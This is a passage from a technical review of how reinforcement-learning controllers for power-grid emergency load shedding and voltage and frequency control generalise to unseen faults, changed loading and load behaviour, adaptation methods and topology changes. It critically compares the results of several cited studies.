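The comparison with MPC is more informative because MPC is not trained, so no fault can be missing from its training. If unfamiliar locations had seriously harmed the policy, MPC with an accurate model should have won most cases. The policy won 57.22% of the 229 cases where the model was accurate. This suggests that it handled most of the new faults about as well as a near-optimal method. The paper does not report how many recoveries failed, so the policy could still have failed badly in a few of the 98 cases it did not win.

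In its 2020 study, the group replaced the learning algorithm with a version of augmented random search that runs many simulations in parallel. They trained the new policy on the same nine scenarios on the 39-bus grid and tested it on 120 faults, again at 30 locations with four durations. It scored higher than the relays in every case that needed load shedding. After a 0.08-second fault at bus 3, for example, the policy restored the voltage at bus 4 and shed about 100 megawatts less than the relays, which did not restore it in time. This fault was new only in its location, and bus 3 connects directly to bus 4, where some of the training faults occurred.

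On the 300-bus grid, the 2020 policy trained on faults lasting 0, 0.05 or 0.08 seconds at nine buses. The tests covered 34 buses and five durations of up to 0.1 seconds, 170 cases in all. The policy scored higher than the relays in 168 cases and performed comparably to MPC. The study does not report how many of the nine training buses were among the 34. If all of them were, 25 locations were new and 18 of the 170 cases exactly repeated training faults.

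The detailed example from this grid is a fault at bus 23, one of the training buses. Only the duration was new, at 0.1 seconds instead of the 0.08 used in training. The policy, MPC and a second learned policy all restored the voltage, while the relays left five buses below the required level.

The second policy had trained on the same faults with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It failed in three of the 170 tests and scored lower than the random-search policy in 162. The study gives no failure count for the random-search policy. The second policy had also earned lower rewards by the end of training, so it may have scored lower in the tests because it learned the task less well overall, rather than because it handled new faults worse.

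All these load-shedding tests used fault durations close to the training range. The longest test fault lasted 0.02 seconds longer than the longest training fault, which is slightly more than one cycle of a 60-hertz grid. None of the tests covered delayed clearance, which can take several times as long.

### How much a comparison with relays can prove

The relays scored over 10,000 points below the policy in more than half of the 170 tests, which indicates that they failed to restore the voltage and received the large penalty. The policy therefore improves on those relay settings, but the comparison gives little information about how close the policy came to failing.

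In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues' relays met the recovery criterion in 0.75% of 2,000 tests on a small two-area grid and in none of 2,000 tests on a 68-bus grid. These relays shed load only after a voltage has fallen below the recovery curve, which already violates the criterion, so their design makes failure almost certain.

The learned policy met the criterion in 98.40% of tests on the small grid (32 failures) and 89.15% on the larger one (217 failures). Its training faults lasted 0.05 to 0.07 seconds, with loads between 90% and 120% of normal, and the test cases apparently came from the same ranges. The policy therefore failed about one in nine tests on the larger grid even under conditions within its training range. Researchers who found the same failure rate at new fault locations would need to measure the rate at familiar ones before attributing the failures to the change in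 location.

Justin and Paternain trained a policy to shed load in frequency emergencies on a 68-bus grid, where certain short circuits would push the frequency out of its safe range. They trained and tested the policy on the same short circuits, varying only the generation and load beforehand. Their best version made an average of 92.2% of the unsafe operating conditions safe, which left about 8% unsafe even without new faults.

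A high success rate can also mean that the test was easy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) describes a policy that adjusts generator output to limit cascading outages. This is a slower task, and the paper does not test unseen faults, but it compares the policy with some very simple alternatives. On a 118-bus grid, the policy succeeded in 97.8% of 1,000 episodes. Running every generator at half of its maximum output succeeded in 97.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results on a 14-bus grid are stronger evidence of learning, even though the policy's success rate was lower, because it succeeded in 95.5% of episodes against 85.6% for the same rule.

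### New faults at a bus the policy already monitors

The safety-trained policy of Vu and colleagues did better than the standard one on a fault at bus 7 of the 39-bus grid, where neither had been trained on faults. The fault was only mildly new, because bus 7 is one of the four buses whose voltage the policy measures and one of the three where it can shed load, and the fault's 0.15-second duration was used in training. A fault near a bus that the policy can neither measure nor control would have been a harder test.

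The paper says the safety-trained policy was better at meeting the recovery criterion after this fault, but it does not say which requirements the standard policy missed. It gives those details only for the fault at bus 4, which was in the training set.

The standard policy missed the criterion even on that familiar fault, so its weaker result at bus 7 can't be attributed purely to a failure to generalise. The reward could explain both results more simply. A bus that recovers after two seconds violates the criterion but avoids the large penalty, which starts only after four. The policy receives a small deduction for each step, which may be smaller than the penalty for shedding more load, so it may have learned exactly the behaviour that the reward favours.

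The safety term f, which training multiplies by λ and adds to the reward, changes this trade-off. Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the fault clears,

f = 0.3² − maxᵢ (Vᵢ − 1.2)²

where Vᵢ is the voltage at bus *i*. If the lowest voltage is 0.92 p.u. and the others are closer to 1.2, f is 0.09 − 0.0784 = 0.0116. If the lowest is 0.88 p.u., f is −0.0124. These values are small, so their influence depends on how far violations during training have raised λ. As λ grows, saving a little load becomes less and less worthwhile if it leaves one bus too low.

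*Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that rises steeply near the limit. For the same period after the fault, the penalty is proportional to

B = Σᵢ 1/(Vᵢ − 0.9)²

The paper argues that B becomes infinite at the limit, so a policy that maximises the reward will almost surely never cross it. The formula does not support this conclusion, because it squares the distance from the limit and so penalises voltages equally on either side. B is 2,500 at both 0.88 and 0.92 p.u., and the penalty shrinks as the voltage falls further below the limit, to only 100 at 0.80 p.u.

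The limit also rises in jumps. At 0.5 seconds it goes from 0.8 to 0.9 p.u., so a voltage of 0.85 p.u. that was acceptable becomes a violation. B is 400 both before and after the jump, which means a voltage can end up below the limit without any increase in B. The ordinary reward still penalises low voltages, and the barrier may encourage a margin above the limit in some cases, but it doesn't guarantee that voltages stay above the limit.

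In the simulations, the barrier-trained policy met the criterion after the fault at bus 4 and did better than the standard policy after the fault at bus 7. The paper uses the same nine training scenarios and two test faults as Vu and colleagues, and it reports that the standard policy missed the same requirements. The two papers' results for the standard policy are therefore probably not independent. Together, the papers tested only one unseen fault, and a policy that failed on half of all new faults would have an even chance of passing that test.

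The barrier paper shows that without a controller, voltages fell far short of the criterion after the fault at bus 4. Neither paper gives the same baseline for bus 7 or shows how relays would have performed there, so it is unclear how difficult the one unseen fault was.

### Separating difficulty from novelty

*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare the two influences. Its controllers keep the ten generators of the 39-bus grid synchronized by charging or discharging energy storage beside each one. Every generator has its own neural network, which reads that generator's speed and angle, its own previous command, and the speeds of the two other generators with the strongest electrical links to it. During training, the algorithm periodically averages the ten networks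 into one (the "federated" part), gives every generator a copy, and lets each copy adapt to its own generator.

The researchers trained the controllers on five faults and tested them on those five and three new ones. Each fault was a three-phase short circuit that protection cleared by disconnecting a line. They simulated each fault with clearing times of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 seconds, and the learned controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 tests.

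They also tested a central controller, which uses a fixed formula and measurements from the whole grid. It needs no training, so differences in its results reflect the difficulty of the faults rather than their novelty. The table shows the average time each method took to stabilise the grid.

| Line disconnected | In training? | Learned controllers (seconds) | Central controller (seconds) | Learned time as a share of central time |
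|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 | Yes | 3.01 | 29.87 | 10% |
| 10–11 | Yes | 11.41 | 38.89 | 29% |
| 21–22 | Yes | 30.95 | 48.76 | 63% |
| 28–29 | Yes | 20.50 | 65.58 | 31% |
| 5–8 | Yes | 1.12 | 39.69 | 3% |
| 16–17 | No | 9.94 | 44.98 | 22% |
| 26–27 | No | 7.05 | 57.86 | 12% |
| 2–3 | No | 11.58 | 20.27 | 57% |

The learned controllers took an average of 13.4 seconds on the training faults and 9.5 seconds on the unseen ones. The central controller was also slightly faster on the unseen faults, at 41.0 seconds against 44.6, so those faults were probably a little easier. To adjust for this, the last column gives the learned controllers' times as a percentage of the central controller's. The average was 27% on training faults and 30% on unseen ones.

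These results don't clearly show that performance drops on unseen faults, but three unseen faults are too few to rule out a drop. Their shares range from 12% to 57%, so replacing one fault could change the average considerably.

Differences in difficulty are much easier to see. The slowest result, 30.95 seconds, came from a training fault, the loss of line 21–22. Training sampled this fault two and a half times as often as three of the other four, so too little practice probably doesn't explain the delay. Al-Refai and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the line, which significantly shifts the state in which the generators can settle.

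The unseen faults were also fairly close to the training ones. One was on line 16–17, which ends at bus 17, where a training fault occurred. Another was at bus 26, which connects directly to both ends of line 28–29, a line in the training set. Their clearing times were all well inside the training range of 0.10 to 0.40 seconds.

The researchers also helped the controllers with each new fault by recalculating which two neighbours each generator should receive information from, based on the network after the line was lost. Some of the adaptation therefore came from a calculation outside the neural networks. In service, a system would have to identify the lost line and update the communication links almost immediately. The researchers did not test the controllers without this calculation, so its contribution is unknown.

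The central controller, a conventional method, also stabilised all 24 cases, so the learned controllers' advantage was in speed and lower power use. A third method, which applied a fixed formula separately at each generator, failed in all 24, so the faults were too hard for at least one simple controller.

Al-Refai and colleagues also describe earlier neural networks that had learned to copy a central controller's actions. These networks copied the actions with little error on recorded data, but they did not consistently keep the grid stable under unseen faults. When every generator relied on its own network, the networks could stabilise the grid only if the generators with the most inertia did most of the controlling. A small copying error can change the state of the grid, so the network then receives measurements further from its training data. A test of generalisation therefore has to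 simulate how the grid responds to the controller's actions.

### When the new disturbance is milder

Hagmar, Le and Eriksson (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control*, show that a simple comparison of rewards can be misleading. Their policy acts every five seconds and handles slower voltage collapses, which develop over minutes. They trained it on a model of the Nordic grid with six disturbances: four line outages and two generator outages. They then tested it in 100 scenarios in which a different line, between buses 4011 and 4021, tripped.

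The policy kept the grid stable in all 100. Its average reward was −42.2 on new scenarios with the training disturbances and −18.3 on those with the unseen one, a generalisation gap of −23.9. By that measure, the policy did much better on the disturbance it had not trained on.

The unseen disturbance was evidently much milder than the training disturbances. A simple rule that sheds 100 megawatts whenever a voltage on the transmission grid falls below 0.90 p.u. also stabilised every scenario, and it shed only 137.5 megawatts with the unseen disturbance, compared with an average of 452 megawatts with the training ones.

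The policy's average shedding fell from 190 to 123.2 megawatts, far less than the rule's. As a result, the rule shed 138% more load than the policy with the familiar disturbances but only 12% more with the new one.

Two explanations are plausible. The rule sheds load late and in large blocks, so it may shed far more than necessary in severe cases but only slightly more in mild ones, where the policy would have less room to improve on it. Or the policy may have reacted too strongly because it had trained mostly on disturbances that would have caused a collapse, and did not distinguish a milder one from them. Hagmar and colleagues did not calculate the minimum shedding needed to keep the grid stable, so it is unclear how much of the 123.2 megawatts was unnecessary.

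## What happens when loading and load behaviour change, and can a controller be adapted in time?

The demand on a grid and the mix of equipment behind it can both change between training and use. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of such changes in their 2021 study of the 300-bus grid, published in a journal in 2022. In 88 of 1,440 test scenarios (6.1%), an ordinary policy failed the voltage recovery criterion, while a second policy, which the researchers had adjusted to the new conditions before the fault, met it. The adjustment took 14 minutes on a large computer and relied on exact knowledge of how the load would behave, which operators rarely have.

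### Similar voltages, different remedies

Heavier loading makes most faults harder to recover from, because lines that carry more current lose more voltage and generators have less reactive power in reserve. Operators routinely measure and forecast loading, so a controller can at least get good information about it.

Load behaviour is harder to observe, and it can change which action is right. Suppose a short circuit pulls the voltage at a bus down to 0.50 p.u. for 0.12 seconds. In the 2021 training simulations, air-conditioner motors stall only below 0.45 p.u., so they keep turning and the voltage recovers without load shedding. In one of the test settings, motors stall after 0.1 seconds below 0.53 p.u., so they stop before the fault clears. The voltage then stays low, and the controller should shed load at once. The two cases look almost the same during the first tenth of a second, because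 all the motors are still turning.

A low voltage does not show how many motors have stalled, because a few on a weak part of the network can lower it as much as many on a strong part. The number matters because each stalled motor adds a large reactive demand. Daly's *Regional Sensitivity to Motor D Stalling* describes a simulated fault in the area of the US utility Idaho Power, whose model contained 1,139 megawatts of air-conditioner motors. The area's reactive demand rose by about 2,200 megavars (the unit of reactive power), nearly two per megawatt of these motors, although other equipment may account for part of the rise.

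An invented example shows how the share of motors affects load shedding. A bus has 100 megawatts of load, each megawatt of stalled motors draws 2 megavars, and the voltage recovers only if the motors draw no more than 60 megavars in total. If motors make up 35% of the load, they draw 70 megavars, and shedding about 14% of the load is enough. If they make up 55%, they draw 110 megavars, and the controller has to shed about 45%. If it can shed at most 20% per decision, it needs one decision in the first case and three in the second.

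*PMU based Monitoring and Mitigation of Delayed Voltage Recovery using Admittances* (2018) describes simulations with motor shares from 10% to 45%. The voltage oscillated after the fault, which made stalling hard to detect from voltages alone, especially when the motor share was small. The load's conductance, roughly how much current it draws at a given voltage, rose suddenly when the motors stalled and was a much clearer sign. The policies of Huang and colleagues receive no current measurements, so they lack this signal.

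Shedding extra load as a precaution risks pushing the voltage too high. Stalled motors overheat, and after about 15 seconds their thermal protection disconnects them, which can also raise the voltage too far. In *An Analysis of the Sensitivity of WECC Grid Planning Models*, Tenza and Ghiocel (2016) raised the motor share by a fifth in simulations of the western North American grid. Voltages above 1.1 p.u. between 8 and 30 seconds became much more frequent. The simulations of the 300-bus grid lasted eight seconds, too short to show this late overvoltage.

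Loading and load composition can also lead to different kinds of failure. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied both in a simulated system with 1,500 megawatts of demand. Higher generator output made generator instability more likely, while a larger share of motors in the load made motor instability more likely.

### Thirty-six new environments

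Huang and colleagues trained their policies under four patterns of generation and load, called power-flow cases. The base case had 22,570 megawatts of load. One case raised every load and generator to 120% of the base level, and another raised them to 135%. The fourth raised load to 150% only in Zone 1, the part of the grid where the controller can shed load, with generation at 115%.

The tests used nine new power-flow cases. Five changed the load everywhere, to 92.4%, 107.7%, 117.2%, 122.5% and 142.1% of the base level. The other four changed it only in Zone 1, to 85.3%, 121.5%, 137.2% and 162.6%. The lowest and highest levels in each group lie outside the training range, so four of the nine cases required the policy to extrapolate.

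Combining each of these cases with four new load models gave 36 environments. The table compares the new models with the single one used in training. The stall delay is how long the voltage must stay below the stall voltage before a motor stalls.

| Use | Share of air-conditioner motors | Stall voltage (p.u.) | Stall delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44% | 0.45 | 0.032 |
| Test | 55% | 0.495 | 0.075 |
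| Test | 55% | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Test | 44% | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Test | 35% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The new load models differ from the training model in ways that can make control harder or easier. A higher stall voltage makes motors stall more easily, but a longer stall delay protects them from short faults. The model with 35% motors is milder than the training model because it has fewer motors and a longer stall delay, with the same stall voltage.

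In each environment the researchers simulated 40 faults at various buses, with random durations between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds. If the durations were spread evenly, about 300 of the 1,440 faults ended before that environment's stall delay had passed, so many of them probably caused no delayed recovery. Training included no such cases because every fault outlasted the 0.032-second delay used there. An ordinary policy might therefore have shed load needlessly in some tests, which lowers the reward but does not count as a failed recovery.

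### The measured failures

The adapted policy earned a higher reward than the ordinary one in 94.69% of the scenarios. In most of these, the margin is weak evidence about safety, because both policies may have restored the voltage while shedding slightly different amounts of load. The 88 failures are more informative. They form a distinct group in which the rewards differ by about 20,000 points, equal to two 10,000-point penalties for late recovery.

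The ordinary policy's failure rate was at least 6.1%. It may have been higher, because if both policies failed in a scenario, their rewards would be similar and comparing them would not reveal the failures. Huang and colleagues do not report how often both policies failed or how often only the adapted policy failed, so the adapted policy's failure rate is unknown.

The 88 cases also cannot be traced to a particular change, because the study does not break them down by loading or load model. Fault duration is another possible cause. The longest training fault lasted 0.08 seconds, and if the test durations were evenly spread, about 80% of the test faults were longer than that.

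In the one failure described in detail, a three-phase short circuit at bus 26 lasts 0.15 seconds. The ordinary policy had trained on faults at this bus, but only ones about half as long. It leaves 11 buses below the required voltage and receives a total reward of −25,833. The adapted policy restores every bus and receives −2,715, and MPC does almost as well with −2,742.

MPC recovered the system from this fault with moderate load shedding, so the fault's difficulty alone does not explain the ordinary policy's failure. The ordinary policy shed more load than the adapted policy and still failed, which suggests that it acted too late or at the wrong buses.

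### How the adaptation works

Domain randomisation produces one compromise policy for all conditions. Huang and colleagues instead give the network an additional input, a short list of numbers called a latent vector and written *c*. It works like a set of dials, which change how the policy responds to the same voltages. If θ stands for the network's weights and J(θ, c, e) for the expected total reward in environment *e*, training looks for

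θ* = argmax over θ of E[max over c of J(θ, c, e)]

The inner maximum means that each environment gets its own best setting of the dials, while all environments share the weights. Finding that setting afresh after every change of the weights would take too long, so the algorithm improves them in turn:

1. Draw three of the four training conditions and 12 faults.
2. Keep the weights fixed. For each condition, search for the latent vector that earns the highest average reward on those faults, using 32 trials.
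3. Keep the latent vectors fixed. Update the weights 20 times with augmented random search, using the 36 combinations of condition and fault.
4. Repeat the whole cycle, 25 times in the 300-bus study.

The search in step 2 uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which every trial is expensive. After each trial it fits a statistical model that gives, for every possible latent vector, a predicted reward μ(c) and an uncertainty σ(c). It next tries the vector with the highest value of

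μ(c) + κ · σ(c)

where κ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain regions over ones that already look good.

Adaptation repeats only the search for a latent vector and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Shortly before the policy goes into service, the operator simulates the forecast condition and searches for the vector that works best in it. Operators can forecast load but not where a fault will occur, so the researchers ran this search on 102 simulated faults, covering 34 buses and three durations. With 32 trials, a single search over all the faults would take 3,264 simulations.

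Other methods adjust all the weights, but they usually do so in small steps and need much more data to change a policy substantially. A third approach trains another network to infer the latent vector from measurements. Huang and colleagues avoided it because such a network can infer a poor vector when the new condition differs from those in training. Their method tests each candidate vector in simulation, so it does not depend on recognising the condition. However, the policy does not revise the vector during the emergency if the forecast is wrong.

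### Is it fast enough?

Training took 11.6 hours, compared with 9.5 hours for the ordinary policy, and adaptation to one environment took 14.1 minutes. Both ran on a cluster with 1,152 processor cores. Qiuhua Huang, a co-author of the study, later gave the adaptation time as 5.3 minutes in *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (2023).

These times fit the researchers' proposed schedule, in which the operator trains the policy a day ahead and adapts it between five minutes and an hour before use. But they depend on the hardware. The 14.1 minutes amount to about 270 core-hours, so a 32-core workstation would need more than eight hours even if the work split perfectly across its cores, and by then the forecast would be out of date.

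Once a fault occurs, the adapted policy is as fast as the ordinary one, taking 0.009 seconds per decision. MPC takes 0.79 seconds, almost eight times the interval between decisions. With adaptation, most of the computing happens before the fault, and in the bus 26 case the adapted policy performed about as well as MPC.

### What the adaptation assumed

The researchers deliberately made the load forecast slightly wrong. For example, they adapted the policy to a grid at 90% of base load and tested it at 92.4%. Across the nine power-flow cases, the load differed from the forecast by 2–3% of base load. That is a reasonable error to allow for in an ordinary short-term forecast, and the adapted policy evidently worked despite it in many scenarios.

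They made no such allowance for load behaviour. The motor share, stall voltage and stall delay were the same in adaptation as in the test, so a policy tested with 55% motors had been tuned on a simulation with exactly 55% motors. The study did not test how much the method depends on knowing the load behaviour in advance, for example by tuning the latent vector for 44% motors and then running the policy with 55%.

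Adaptation also exposed the policy to more faults. The search used 102 faults, spread across 34 buses and lasting up to 0.18 seconds, whereas the ordinary policy had trained on faults at nine buses lasting up to 0.08 seconds. Some of the adapted policy's advantage may come from this wider range of faults rather than from a better fit to the load. Training the ordinary policy on the same 102 faults would separate the two effects.

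All four training conditions had the same load model, so the latent vector never had to represent differences in motor behaviour. The search still found settings that worked with other load models. One plausible reason is that heavier loading and a larger share of stalling motors often call for a similar change, such as earlier or heavier shedding, so a latent vector that had learned to represent differences in loading remained useful. This might not extend to loads that behave completely differently.

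### How well do operators know their load?

Tenza and Ghiocel report that the load models utilities use for planning have more than 130 parameters. To find out which ones matter, they varied the parameters one at a time for four utilities in the western grid, including the stall voltage (0.3 to 0.8 p.u.) and the stall delay (0.017 to 0.25 seconds). Raising the stall voltage greatly increased the number of delayed recoveries, and lengthening the stall delay greatly reduced it. A larger motor share also increased the number, though the effect was weaker for the 20% change they tested.

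The stall voltages in the 300-bus study ran only from 0.45 to 0.53 p.u., less than a fifth of the range that Tenza and Ghiocel considered worth exploring. Its tests of new load behaviour were therefore fairly narrow in one of the parameters that matter most.

Utilities may also be badly wrong about the type of load they serve. Daly checked the model of Idaho Power's area with the engineers who plan its local distribution lines, and the corrections cut the residential share of peak demand from about 60% to about 30%. Air-conditioner motors are mostly a residential load, so an error of this size could change the estimated motor share by far more than the 11-percentage-point gap between the training model and the highest test value in the 300-bus study.

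In Daly's figures for a summer peak, the motor share averages 19% across the western grid and ranges from 6% in Alberta to 34% in El Paso. The 300-bus study's values, 35% to 55%, are all higher than any of these area averages. They are possible, because single buses in residential districts can be well above their area's average, but they represent places with an unusually large amount of air conditioning.

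Some planning models leave out motor stalling altogether. According to a project report from WECC (2024), which coordinates reliability in the western grid, the current way to deal with simulated delayed recoveries is to set the stall delay to a large number such as 999 seconds. The motors then never stall, and the violation disappears from the simulation. Adapting a policy with that model would fit it to a grid where delayed voltage recovery almost never happens. Daly recommends that utilities stop disabling stalling and correct their load data instead.

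A recording of a real event can improve the estimate but may still leave it uncertain. *Two-stage WECC Composite Load Modeling* (2019) fitted a load model to a simulated delayed recovery in which air-conditioner motors made up 52% of the load. The method correctly identified them as the largest component but estimated their share at 39.7%. That error of 12 percentage points is about as large as the difference between 44% and 55%, and it occurred even though the recording was clean and the structure of the model was known.

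New kinds of load add to the problem. *Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers* (2026) trained load models on voltage dips that stayed above 0.75 p.u. and tested them on dips that fell below 0.65 p.u. It measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. A model with a built-in physical structure fell from 0.935 on shallow dips to 0.750 on deep ones. On the deep dips, a neural network with memory scored 0.033 and a simpler network scored −1.43. All three are load models, not controllers, but an operator who used either neural network to adapt a controller would be tuning it to predictions that are nearly useless in severe faults.

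Better information about load helps even when the controller stays the same. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) shows this for a slower task than emergency control, in which a fixed rule is used to keep a grid running under uncertain demand. Correcting the rule's load estimates kept the grid running substantially longer.

An operator who is unsure how the load will behave could find latent vectors for four load models in advance, which would take just under an hour on the cluster that Huang and colleagues used. But the controller would have to choose among them when a fault occurs, and the first voltage measurements may not be enough to tell which one fits. Alternatively, the operator could tune one latent vector on all four load models together. That would bring back the compromise that adaptation was meant to avoid, though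 over a narrower range of conditions.

### Correcting the action instead of the policy

*Make Safe Decisions in Power System* (Bi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds a safety check to the policy. For each fault on a list, a separate policy calculates in advance how much load to shed if that fault occurs. The controller takes the current power flows, voltages and generator outputs as input, so it has direct information about loading that the controllers of Huang and colleagues get only through voltages.

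A second neural network, trained on simulated outcomes, estimates the security margin D(s, a), a measure of how far the grid in state *s* would be from instability after action *a*. If the margin is below a chosen level ε, the controller changes the action in small steps,

a(new) = a + λ · ∇D(s, a)

where the gradient ∇D gives the direction in which a change of shedding improves the margin fastest, and λ is the step size. It stops when the estimated margin reaches ε.

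Bi and colleagues trained the policies on the 39-bus grid. During training, the load in each of three zones ranged from 60% to 100% of its base level, and the share of dynamic load, such as motors, ranged from 50% to 60%. For one of the faults, they then drew 100 unseen scenarios from a wider range of loading and dynamic load. The policy violated the stability limits in 26 of these scenarios without the correction and in six with it. The corrected controller shed about 17% more load on average.

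The 26% failure rate is among the highest that researchers have measured for a learned controller under changed load conditions. The paper gives no matching count for the uncorrected policy under familiar conditions, so it is unclear how much of the failure rate comes from the change. Bi and colleagues attribute the six remaining failures to very rare cases that the margin network had not captured. If the network overestimates the margin, it will allow an unsafe action, and this is most likely in conditions unlike its training data.

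The researchers also tested a simplified model of the grid in Guangdong, a Chinese province with a high industrial load. The uncorrected policy violated the limits 12 times, and the corrected one never did. They reserved 1,000 cases for testing but had time to use only a selection of them, so these counts do not give a failure rate.

### Adaptive frequency control

A similar problem affects frequency controllers, because the right response depends on the grid's inertia, the energy stored in its spinning generators. Wind and solar plants usually add little inertia, so the total changes with the weather. When inertia is low, frequency falls faster after the grid loses a generator, and the controller has less time to act.

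*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fast Frequency Control in Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2020) cut the inertia of two generators by 30% after training a policy for 10,000 episodes. The reward fell, but the policy still stopped the drop in frequency. The paper attributes the lower reward to the greater effort that a grid with less inertia requires, so the fall reflects added difficulty at least as much as poor generalisation.

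Wan, Sun and colleagues, in *AdapSafe* (2023), combined adaptation with a safety correction and tested the two separately. They used a simplified model of the British grid in 2030 that treats the whole country as one point:

2H · d(Δf)/dt + D · Δf = ΔPg + ΔPv − ΔPe

Here Δf is the frequency deviation, H the inertia and D the natural damping from loads. ΔPe is the power imbalance after a generator is lost, ΔPg the response of the remaining generators, and ΔPv the additional power from renewable plants, which the policy controls. The researchers varied the inertia, the imbalance and a setting of the generators' own controls between tasks.

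A network with memory summarises recent measurements into a description of the current condition. The algorithm then adapts the policy using data from that condition and from similar training tasks. The safety correction uses a model of the grid to predict the frequency, and changes the policy's action only as much as needed to keep the predicted frequency within limits. A statistical model estimates the error in those predictions.

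In 50 test tasks, the controller without adaptation or the safety correction let the frequency fall more than 0.8 hertz below normal 57 times (one task can contain several breaches). Adaptation alone reduced the count to 22, the safety correction alone to 12, and the two together to zero. With both, the average power adjustment was less than half of that with the correction alone.

Zero failures in 50 tasks is limited evidence of safety, because it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The largest fall in frequency was 0.797 hertz, only 0.003 hertz inside the limit. The researchers drew the test tasks from the same ranges as the training tasks, and a grid with slightly less inertia than any in training could well have crossed the limit. Wan and colleagues describe the safety as guaranteed, but their method can relax the safety condition when no permitted action satisfies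 it.

The method also needs data from the new condition before it can adapt fully. Each episode in these experiments begins with the loss of a large generator, which an operator could not cause on a real grid. The operator would have to simulate the episodes, which again requires an accurate model. *Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia* (2022) avoids this step by using data to design controllers that work under changing inertia from the start.

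### Tests on a larger grid and on local networks

After the 300-bus study, the same research group trained a policy on an artificial model of the Texas grid with about 3,000 buses. Qiuhua Huang describes a training set of 14,000 scenarios, which combined 100 power-flow cases with 0.1-second faults at 140 buses. The 56,000 test scenarios used 200 power-flow cases and 280 fault buses, with faults lasting from 0.08 to 0.4 seconds. The policy earned a higher reward than rule-based load shedding in 99.74% of the training scenarios and 99.7% of the test scenarios, and it shed 26% less load on average in the tests.

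The test faults lasted up to four times as long as those in training, a much wider gap than in the group's earlier work, and the policy's advantage hardly changed. But the training and test power-flow cases came from the same two months of conditions, so the loading was probably not very new. The comparison also has the usual weakness that a policy can beat simple rules without meeting the recovery criterion. Huang reports changes in power flow and faults between training and testing, but none in load behaviour, so the main uncertainty of the 300-bus study remains.

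An, Zhang and colleagues, in *Active Distribution Network Voltage Control Strategy Considering the Emergency Faults* (2026), apply adaptation to local distribution networks, where the controllers adjust the reactive power of solar inverters. Instead of searching for a latent vector, they look for starting weights from which a few updates lead to a good policy. The algorithm trains copies of the networks on several tasks and moves the shared starting weights towards the results:

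θ(new) = θ + ε · Σₕ (θₕ − θ)

where θₕ are the weights after training on task *h*, and ε is the step size.

The tasks can require opposite changes to the weights, for example if one needs more reactive power and another less. An and colleagues measure how well these changes agree in each layer of the neural network and take smaller steps in layers where they conflict. On a 33-node power network with four solar plants, the policy reached high rewards in all 50 test tasks after 15 updates. In 20 scenarios on this power network and 20 on a 69-node one, every voltage stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u.

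The reported gain over ordinary training was about 110% after 20 updates, even without the special treatment of conflicting layers. This percentage is hard to interpret because rewards on this task range from about −4 to 2, and a percentage change means little for a quantity that can be close to zero. The task is also slower than load shedding after a fault, since the solar data come at three-minute intervals. If each update needed a new reading, 15 updates would take 45 minutes, whereas a controller facing stalled motors has about 1.5 seconds to restore the voltage.

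## What happens when lines are lost or the network is a different one?

Losing a single line can change how every bus responds to a fault and to load shedding, and network layouts do not vary along a scale as loading does.

The clearest measurements of how much lost lines or a changed network harm a learned policy come from a slower task, in which the controller relieves overloaded lines in five-minute steps. Learned policies often fail at this task when lines drop out, and controllers that simulate their options before acting usually last longer. For load shedding within seconds, researchers have designed policies to cope with changing network layouts, but there is much less evidence on layouts absent from training.

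### How one outage changes the whole grid

A matrix relates the currents that enter a grid to the voltages at its buses. Removing one line changes only four entries of this matrix, but it can change every entry of the inverse, on which the voltages depend. A policy may have learned that shedding a fifth of the load at one bus is enough to restore the voltage at another, but that may no longer be true after an outage elsewhere.

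The effect of an outage also depends on which other lines are already out. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use a standard approximation for this. Suppose line *e* runs from bus *i* to bus *j*, and let D(ℓ) be the fraction of any extra power sent from *i* to *j* that flows over line ℓ. When line *e* trips, the flow on line ℓ changes from f(ℓ) to

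f(ℓ) + f(e) · D(ℓ) / (1 − D(e))

If three identical lines join two buses and carry 30 megawatts each, D is 1/3 for every line and the fraction in the formula is 1/2, so after one outage the other two lines carry 45 megawatts each. D is then 1/2 and the fraction is 1, so a second outage moves all 45 megawatts onto the last line, which then carries 90. Training only on single outages does not cover this second step. If line *e* is the only link between two parts of the grid, D(e) is 1 and the formula divides by zero, because losing the line splits the grid. The approximation ignores voltage and reactive power, so it cannot show how an outage affects recovery from stalled motors.

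Switching inside substations creates many more layouts. A substation in these models has two busbars, and operators can move lines, generators and loads between them. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) count about 1.88 × 10²¹ possible layouts for a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines.

An ordinary neural network has separate weights for each input, which makes it poorly suited to lost lines and different grids. The load-shedding policy for the 300-bus grid takes 200 inputs in a fixed order, so it cannot run on a 39-bus grid. It still runs after a line outage, but its weights reflect the grid as it was before the outage. Adding the status of every line to the inputs helps only if training included outages of those lines, because otherwise the policy has not learned how losing them affects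 the grid.

### What a graph neural network does differently

A graph neural network represents the grid as a set of nodes joined by edges and repeats one calculation at every node. In the version that de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, took as their starting point, each generator, load and line end is a node. The calculation is

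h(u, k+1) = σ( W₁ · h(u, k) + W₂ · Σᵥ h(v, k) + b )

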